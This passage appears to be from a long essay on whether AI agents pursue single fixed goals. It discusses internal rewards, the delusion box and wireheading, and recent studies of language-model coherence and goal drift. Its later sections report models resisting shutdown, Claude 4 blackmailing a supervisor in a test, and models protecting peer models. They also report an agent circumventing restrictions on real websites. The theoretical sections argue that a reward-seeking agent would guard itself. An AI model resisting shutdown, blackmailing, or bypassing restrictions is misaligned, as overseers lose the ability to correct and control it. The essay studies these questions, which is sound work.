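Heylighen goes further than the essay and argues that a capable agent has to be "flexible and opportunistic". People pursue conflicting aims in different situations. A hungry man eats without restraint, then remembers that he wants to lose weight once he is less hungry. An animal approaching food may run in fear if it hears a twig crack. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because it lets living things respond to dangers and opportunities they could not have predicted. He thinks an AI that pursued only one goal, such as making paperclips, would never get beyond a small niche.

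Heylighen's main reason is again that no computer could evaluate a complete utility function. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to account for hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would increase the risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that an agent needs many learned values to identify what is relevant before it starts to calculate.

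Chess fits Heylighen's argument poorly, because computer programs play it far better than any person while pursuing a single fixed goal. They examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can shorten a search, but objects that most work for only one kind of problem. However, an agent could learn many such rules and use them all for the same final goal.

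An agent also does not have to list every obstacle. A factory owner's savings will help with problems she never imagined, so an agent has more reason to want general resources when the world is unpredictable.

An agent with a fixed final goal could also have most of the flexibility he describes. A shop that exists only to make a profit may sell ice cream in summer and umbrellas in winter, and stop selling either if people stop buying it. An animal that wanted only to survive would still have good reason to run when it heard the twig crack. A machine whose only goal was to get more paperclips might have to learn chemistry, law and politics, so a single goal need not confine it to a niche.

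The dieter is a better example of goals that change, but it's not obvious that the change helps him. He may pay for a cake in the evening and for the gym the next morning. If he is like the agent with the blocks, he would do better to settle on a sensible amount of cake.

A defender of changing goals could reply that there may be no fixed goal behind this flexibility. The shop's owner wants money, but how much she cares about it may have changed several times in her life. A boy who wants to play good video games keeps changing his mind about which games are good as he gets better at them. Perhaps such goals form when they are useful and disappear when they are not, without the agent trying to preserve them. This seems true of many human wants. But it only shows that a fairly capable agent can do without a fixed final goal, not that having one would make it less capable.

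Heylighen's argument is more convincing for agents that have little time to think. Thirst makes an animal drink long before it could work out that it might die of dehydration, so a few built-in wants can be faster and more reliable than deriving every action from one goal. An agent that can plan ahead could get much of the same benefit by adopting a sub-goal of drinking regularly.

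## Do goals about its own internal states hold an agent back?

An internal goal is a goal about the agent's own states, such as its energy level, its comfort, how much it is learning, or the reward signal it receives. Thirst is an example, since it concerns the state of an animal's own body. The paperclip machine's goal is not internal, because it concerns the world outside the machine.

The two kinds of goal lead to different choices when an agent can change how things seem to it without changing how they are. For example, a father who wants his daughter to be well would refuse a drug that made him believe she was well while she was ill, but a father who wanted only to feel sure she was well could get everything he wanted by taking it.

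Goals about its own internal states don't necessarily hold an agent back, even though it might satisfy them and achieve nothing else. Animals have many such goals, and in some experiments artificial agents did better at an external task when they pursued something other than that task.

### Rewarding an agent for something else

A designer who wants a robot to find food would normally reward it for finding food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask which reward would be best to build in. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads a particular agent to the best results by the designer's measure. In simplified notation:

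R* = argmax over R of E[ F(h) | R, θ ]

Here R is the reward the agent pursues, and θ stands for the agent's limits, such as how far ahead it can plan. The history h is everything that then happens, and F(h) is the designer's score for it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. Each row was a dead-end corridor, and one of the three had a worm at its end. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's score was the number of worms eaten. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it kept no record of which corridors it had just searched.

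The alternative reward gave the bird something for eating and something for doing what it had not done lately:

1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after 20 steps earns 0.95. This is a crude form of curiosity, because it depends on the bird's own history and not on worms. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture and found one that weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. Their results, averaged over 200 trials, work out as follows:

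| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded mostly for novelty | 14,900 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 23,060 |

The bird that cared only about worms did far worse than one with no goal. It probably got stuck where it first found food. No new worm could appear there until the bird had eaten one elsewhere, and it assumed that moves it had never tried would do nothing. The other bird searched the remaining corridors out of curiosity.

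The benefit depended on how limited the bird was. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. With eight moves of planning, no other reward could improve on the designer's own. Between these depths, the internal reward helped, sometimes at least as much as two extra moves of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from it.

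One can object that the researchers tried out many rewards in the same grid where they later scored the bird, so the winning reward carried information about that grid that the bird hadn't worked out for itself. They partly answered this with two other small worlds, one with a dark room where the bird lost track of its position and one with a fan that blew it backwards. The best reward for the dark room penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions often failed. In the windy world, a bird with that reward ate about 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 for a bird with a reward tuned for that world and 34 for one with the designer's reward. The benefit therefore carried over to another world, but the two grids were very similar.

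Searching through every candidate reward also becomes impractical in larger problems, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that uses the agent's experience to adjust its internal reward during its life.

### Keeping the body steady

An animal's needs suggest a more systematic way to define an internal reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has a set point for each internal variable, such as water or temperature, and its reward is the reduction in its distance from those set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, call this distance the drive:

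D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how sharply the drive grows with distance from the set points.

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and water is the animal's only need. Its drive is then the square of its distance from the set point. If it is 5 units short, a drink of 1 unit lowers the drive from 25 to 16, a reward of 9. If it is 1 unit short, the same drink gives a reward of 1. If it is already at the set point, the drink takes it 1 unit past and the reward is −1. Needs also affect one another. An animal that is well fed and 2 units short of water gets a reward of 3 from the drink, but if it is also 5 units short of food, the reward falls to about 0.3.

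Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is the same as keeping the body steady, provided that the agent discounts later rewards. If we add up the rewards over an endless series of steps, with discount rate γ, nearly everything cancels:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering its later drives, and the nearest ones count most. Without discounting, only the starting and final drives would matter. An animal whose drive fell from 4 to 0 at once would earn 4, and so would one whose drive first rose to 9, stayed there a while and then fell to 0, even though the second animal might have died on the way. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the set point still earns 4, but a detour with two steps at 9 earns only about 2.3.

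An agent with this reward can also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received alcohol each day after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to compensate in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) adds that such an agent may accept a larger deviation for a while to reduce its total deviation in the long run, much as a fever helps to end an infection.

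The proof shows that the reward keeps the body steady, but it doesn't show that keeping the body steady achieves anything else. A designer who wants the agent to deliver parcels has to connect internal regulation to that task. *Interoceptive machine framework*, a 2026 proposal for artificial agents, does this with a weight, λ, that sets how much internal regulation counts relative to the task.

Suppose a delivery is worth 1 to a robot, and draining its battery adds 4 units of internal cost, which the robot multiplies by a weight λ. It will make the delivery if λ is below 0.25, and otherwise it will stay on its charger. The variables in *Interoceptive machine framework* include energy, heat and strain on moving parts, so a moderate weight could stop a robot from wrecking itself to deliver one more parcel.

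### One learner or one for each need

An agent with several needs can add them into a single reward or have a separate learner for each. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs. The agent lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell slightly at every step. It could see only the squares around it and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

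One version used a single network, which received the combined homeostatic reward. The other used four smaller networks with about the same total number of parameters. All four received the full input, but each was rewarded for only one need. To choose a move, the agent added up the four networks' values for each option. For example, if the food network gives left a 3 and right a 0, and the water network gives left a 1 and right a 5, the agent goes right, because right totals 5 and left totals 4.

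The single learner needed a long initial period of mostly random moves to do well. The agent with four learners made almost no random moves and did at least as well as the best single learner. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when one learner determines where the agent goes, the others learn about places they would not have chosen. In the example, the food learner learns what lies to the right because the agent went there when it was thirsty.

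Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above any level the agents had encountered. The agent with a single learner stopped managing its other three needs properly and showed no clear recovery, while the agent with four learners kept them steady.

Part of this difference may come from the formula for the combined reward. With one level stuck 15 units above its set point, reducing another shortage from 2 to 1 gives the single learner a reward of only about 0.03, compared with 3 if that shortage were its only need. Each separate learner still gets the full 3. A different way of combining the needs might have helped the single learner a lot.

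A larger study in *PNAS*, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments, including ones that changed over time. Agents with separate learners again explored without outside prompting, coped with the changes, and kept their levels steady even as the number of needs grew. The study attributes this to the built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations. In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, which uses a different kind of model, an agent with competing drives followed a shrinking area of comfortable temperature in 50 runs without neglecting any of its needs.

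These results are good evidence that splitting up the learning can help, but weaker evidence about how many goals an agent should have. Both of Dulberg's agents had the same four needs, and the one with four learners still added up their values before it moved. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports faster learning and better generalisation in agents that divide the work differently, with separate modules for representing the situation, estimating value and choosing actions. An agent with one final goal could use any of these designs.

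### The delusion box

The agents discussed so far could change their internal states only by doing something useful, such as finding water. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine an agent with a "delusion box" between the world and its senses. The agent can program the box to change whatever passes through. The box stands for any shortcut like this, including rewiring the hardware that delivers the agent's reward.

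They consider four agents, all ideal planners with unlimited computing power:

| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| A goal defined by what it observes | Fakes the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Makes its inputs perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge | Leaves the box alone, or at least doesn't keep using it |

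The reward-seeker need not be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P and expects an average reward of r without using it, where 1 is the maximum. Trying the box is worth at least P. Not trying it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it full reward. So it will use the box by the time that:

P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

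If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box is there.

The goal-seeker may need even less confidence. The value of its success halves with each step of delay, so if reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will prefer to fake it once P exceeds 1/128. The knowledge-seeker is different because it wants observations it couldn't have predicted, and it can't learn anything about the outside world from a box it programmed itself.

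Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a person on drugs, but note that it keeps its ability to reason. It also still sees the world, because it has changed only its reward. The agents that seek a goal or correct predictions have to replace what they see, so they stop seeing the world.

Unlike the paperclip machine, their goal-seeker has the goal of observing certain things, so faking the observations achieves it. Bill Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by defining utility on the agent's model of the world. A machine whose goal was actual paperclips would predict that the box would produce none, so it would have no reason to use it. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has worse problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

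An agent trained with rewards also does not necessarily have the reward signal as its goal. The agent in the maze learned to go after keys, even though keys gave it no reward. The argument about the box therefore applies to agents that plan to maximise their reward signal, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

### A satisfied agent still has something to lose

An agent that can give itself full reward may still be dangerous, because it may act to keep its program from being changed. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that gets full reward by using a box, in an environment that can change the agent's program. In a simple case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that cannot use the box, so the agent gets full reward exactly as long as its original program is running. Its best behavior is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

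Suppose an agent gives itself 1 unit of reward a day, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone will shut it down for good. It can expect about 100 units in total. Reducing the risk to 0.1 per cent would raise that to about 1,000. A secure power supply, spare parts and guards would be worth having, and the agent has no other use for its time. If it cared only about the next few days, protection would be worth much less.

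Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might look for a safe place to use the box. It could hide, negotiate or eliminate threats. An agent that hid might bother nobody, but one that considered people a threat and was strong enough to remove them could be as dangerous as one whose goal was to make paperclips. Some inward-looking agents would be bad at fighting, though. The prediction-seeker has to watch the world to avoid danger, but watching it leads to the prediction errors it wants to avoid.

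Heylighen thinks people worry too much about AI systems defending themselves. He argues that living things evolved a drive to maintain themselves, but nobody has built one into AI, and a program that loses its electricity simply stops. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a survival instinct. But planning for future rewards is enough to make Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protect itself, even without such an instinct.

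Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for a general AI, because it behaves as its designers intended. But it would also try to survive, and it might want vast resources for its experiments. Curiosity gives it no reason to care how those experiments affect people. Simpler forms of curiosity also have a problem similar to the box. An agent rewarded for surprise may sit forever in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture.

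### When a stand-in replaces the aim

Heylighen describes an animal's senses and feelings as substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These substitutes sometimes fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but animals that regularly make such mistakes leave fewer descendants, and evolution has added further checks where the existing ones failed. An artificial agent's internal reward gets no such correction unless its designers keep comparing the results with what they wanted.

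A body also limits how far an animal can cheat by changing what it feels. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes an agent's body as vulnerable if its internal state becomes harder to repair as it gets worse. A hungry animal that could switch off its hunger would still starve if it stopped eating. If it planned ahead, it would have to keep eating even without feeling hungry.

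An internal goal therefore works as a stand-in for an outer aim as long as the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what the aim requires. The curious bird could earn its reward only by moving around the grid, which was also how it found worms. A delivery robot with the goal of avoiding a low battery reading will go to a charger if it can't alter the gauge. If it can, it may set the gauge to full and run out of power in the street before delivering its parcels. A robot that looks further ahead may not deliver them either, because it may stay plugged in and guard the socket.

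An agent that plans well has less need of an internal goal as a stand-in for the outer aim, as the bird with eight moves of planning showed, and is more likely to find a way to alter the gauge. Internal goals are therefore most useful to agents that are too limited to pursue the outer aim directly and cannot easily tamper with their own signals. For a more capable agent, designers would do better to make the final goal about the world and leave keeping its battery charged as a sub-goal.

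## Do today's AI systems behave like single-minded agents?

Language models now work on tasks for hours, so researchers can check how steadily they pursue a goal. One way is to compare a model's mistakes across attempts. A model that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, while a model with no stable goal, or with a goal it can't pursue reliably, should fail in different ways.

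### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each. They split each model's error into a part that repeats, which comes from bias, and a part that varies, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a coding agent writes the same program 30 times, and 24 of the versions pass a test. The error is the share that fail, 0.2. The average result is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of a perfect 1, so the squared bias is 0.04. The remaining 0.16, or 80 per cent of the error, is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this percentage "error-incoherence". If only three versions passed, the error would be 0.9 and the squared bias 0.81, so variance would make up 10 per cent.

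The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But even among answers to the same question, this share was much larger for the longer answers, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

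Larger models made fewer errors. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably.

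Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where training rewards the wrong thing. A more capable model might then pursue the wrong goal more consistently.

The study grew out of a suggestion that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, made in 2023, that more intelligent entities behave less as if they had a single goal. He tested this with a survey of 15 people, who were not told his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behavior. Entities ranked as more intelligent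 tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The impressions of 11 people are weak evidence. These people also knew far more about quarrels inside a government than about a beetle's conflicting impulses, which may be the only reason simple creatures looked more consistent to them.

The experiments on models are limited in a different way, because inconsistent errors do not imply inconsistent goals. A chess player who makes a different blunder in each game still wants to win every game. The results are therefore better evidence of how reliably models achieve an assigned goal than of whether they have lasting goals of their own. One example is more relevant to whether models have lasting goals. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. But they chose this example because its answers were among the most variable in the dataset.

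### Do models contradict themselves?

Even a perfectly consistent agent may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care which answer it gives. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. An agent with a gap in its preferences could also choose differently each time without contradicting itself.

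Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that had clear answers or high stakes. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another asks what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. They put each question to each model 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, separating any that no single agent could sincerely stand behind together. The score is the effective number of positions a model takes:

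exp(−Σ pₖ × ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. The score is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. If one answer out of 20 contradicts the rest, the score is about 1.2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

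Versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow data did much worse. A version trained to write insecure code scored about 2.4 and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when the researchers asked who it was. Another was trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography. It often said it was Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" Safety researchers use models like these as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, but a model that changes its identity from one answer to the next is a poor example of an agent that consistently pursues a bad goal.

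Some of these versions had also become worse at mathematics, which may explain part of their inconsistency, but the Hitler version had not. Mixing in ordinary examples restored normal consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics answers. This suggests that narrow training causes much of the inconsistency, although the researchers ran only a few such trials.

The leading models are highly consistent partly because of the choice of questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models to answer exactly this sort of question, and do not claim that a good score proves a model coherent. The result suggests that these models take stable positions across conversations, which is relevant to whether their final goals change. It does not suggest that they have only one final goal, since a model that always opposes drunk driving and always tells people to return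 a lost wallet may care about several things.

Graham and colleagues also found a flaw in how *The Hot Mess of AI* measures incoherence. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question nine times. If it is right eight times, its error-incoherence is 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, its error-incoherence is only 0.125. The measure can therefore rise just because a model has become more accurate. In the coding example, too, the share of the error that comes from variation equals the pass rate.

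They tried four other measures on the same data, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. In all three model families, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest questions, so the claim that larger models are less coherent on hard questions looks doubtful. The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, because the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the same flaw can't easily explain it.

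### Keeping a goal through a long task

An agent that takes a clear position in a short conversation may still stray from its goal during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage an imaginary investment fund. Each model had standing instructions to pursue one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

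The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget a model put into suitable shares under pressure than without it. When the instructions simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal.

In another experiment, the models had to pursue profit first so that they could reduce emissions later, and to notice when the fund had grown large enough to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its original goal after 16 rounds of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it almost perfectly after 64. The most common failure was keeping old shares in polluting companies, rather than buying more of them.

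The models may just have been copying their own past behavior, though they look like Allport's miser, who kept saving after he had stopped buying anything. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

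Newer models do better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others withstood the same kind of pressure for 30 rounds with almost no drift. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several of them drifted too. Some identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but never sold the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading experiments. An agent firmly committed to its goal would have corrected its predecessor's choices rather than follow them.

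A model may also depart from its instructions because it favors a different value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with an instruction that favored one value over another and code comments that argued for the opposite. When told to skip repeated security checks to save time, GPT-5 mini disobeyed more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the instruction favored security, comments in favor of speed had little effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar bias towards privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

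These models do not act as if only the assigned goal mattered. They seem to weigh it against values from their training, and arguments that appeal to those values gradually move them away from the goal. It is harder to tell whether their goals change, because a comment warning that auditors have found a serious privacy problem gives a model new information that an agent with fixed goals might reasonably act on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers still have no standard way to tell goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

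When nobody tries to divert them, models from autumn 2026 keep to a goal for hours. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build games from written descriptions, starting with an empty folder. A typical game took several hours and about 1,000 model calls. Another language model reviewed a sample of each agent's actions and judged that between 96 and 100 per cent served the task for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

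The agents were more flexible about their plans than about their goals. In the last quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's work on the largest games, 91 per cent of its sampled actions followed its original plan, and all of them served the goal. Most of the departures came from changes approved after it had written the plan. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to behave this way, keeping its final goal while revising its sub-goals. But the goal lasted only as long as the task, and the same model will build a racing game for one task and a fighting game for the next if people ask for them.

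Kimi K3 stayed on task almost as well as the two OpenAI models, but players usually preferred the OpenAI models' games. This fits the claim that stable goals and ability don't always go together, although all three agents compared had very stable goals.

### Stopping too late or too early

An agent whose goal could never be satisfied would keep working on a task after finishing it, and some trained agents do. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on runs of different lengths. Training on the longest runs made an agent better at recovering from setbacks but also more likely to keep working after it had solved the task. On one task, an agent trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while the agent trained on the longest runs succeeded in three and averaged 23. On another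 task, the agent trained on the longest runs often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the program trying to fix it.

The extra work here made success less likely, unlike the repeated checks that Bostrom's machine makes on its 32 paperclips. This work looks more like a habit that training has made too strong than the pursuit of a goal that nothing can satisfy.

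Other agents stop too soon. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on long computer tasks in July 2026. The best, Grok 4.5, completed 28 per cent of the tasks, and the average was about 6 per cent. Many agents ran out of time after making some progress. Those that stopped on their own had often left the task unfinished because they had not checked their work properly. An agent that no degree of certainty could satisfy would have kept checking.

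### Why do some models resist shutdown?

Some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Partway through a simple task, each model learned that continuing would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time when they had not been told to allow it.

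Instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction added that it applied even if the task was unfinished, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over everything else. Oddly, models were less likely to allow the shutdown when their standing instructions told them to than when the user did.

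One possible explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves, which would fit the theoretical argument that survival helps with almost any goal. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade Research, which ran the trials, has instead proposed that the models have a drive to complete the task they are given. The models had instructions both to finish the work and to allow the shutdown, so a third possibility is that they were confused about which took priority.

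A model that valued survival for its own sake should resist shutdown even after finishing its task, and should resist more if the shutdown were permanent. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested three models and found that they complied every time if the request came after they had finished the task, and that making the shutdown permanent did not increase their resistance. Clearer instructions removed the resistance entirely, and Thorstad notes that this was true even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. This is good evidence that a wish to survive did not cause the resistance in those models, although they may have realized that it was only a test.

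Persistence is harder to separate from confusion, because a clear order to put the shutdown first clarifies the task for a confused model but also gives a persistent model a new priority. Confusion explains Grok 4's behavior least convincingly, since it usually resisted even after the researchers had clarified the instruction.

People who worry about instrumental goals can accept that the models had no lasting goal of survival. A model that resists shutdown because it would otherwise fail at its task is still treating survival as a means, and it could work this out again for each new task. On this view, the danger is that people would have to foresee and forbid every harmful means separately. The reply is that if a model takes both its goal and its limits from instructions, people can include a general rule that the limits come first. Such a model would be much easier to control than one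 with a long-term goal of its own. Thorstad adds that one kind of task, in which resistance did no serious harm, is a poor basis for predicting what a model would do in a catastrophe.

In other tests, an unfinished task is a less plausible explanation. In one fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a later variant, Anthropic gave models no particular goal and told them their replacement would have the same aims, yet most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

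In experiments at the University of California, models also acted to protect other models (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Yang notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models often protect one another without any explicit incentive. A model that cared only about its own survival, or only about its task, would have no obvious reason to do this.

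Unwanted persistence also occurs outside shutdown tests. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic was looking for cases where something had gone wrong, so the report does not show how often Claude stops when it should.

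Claude gave up the blocked route and found another way to pursue the task. A model that refused to drop a sub-goal in the simplest sense would have kept trying the same route. If completing the task was Claude's final goal, switching routes was an effective way to pursue it. But if Claude cared about the task only as a way of doing what people wanted, it held on to a sub-goal that no longer served its purpose, since the people who set the restriction presumably wanted Claude to respect it.
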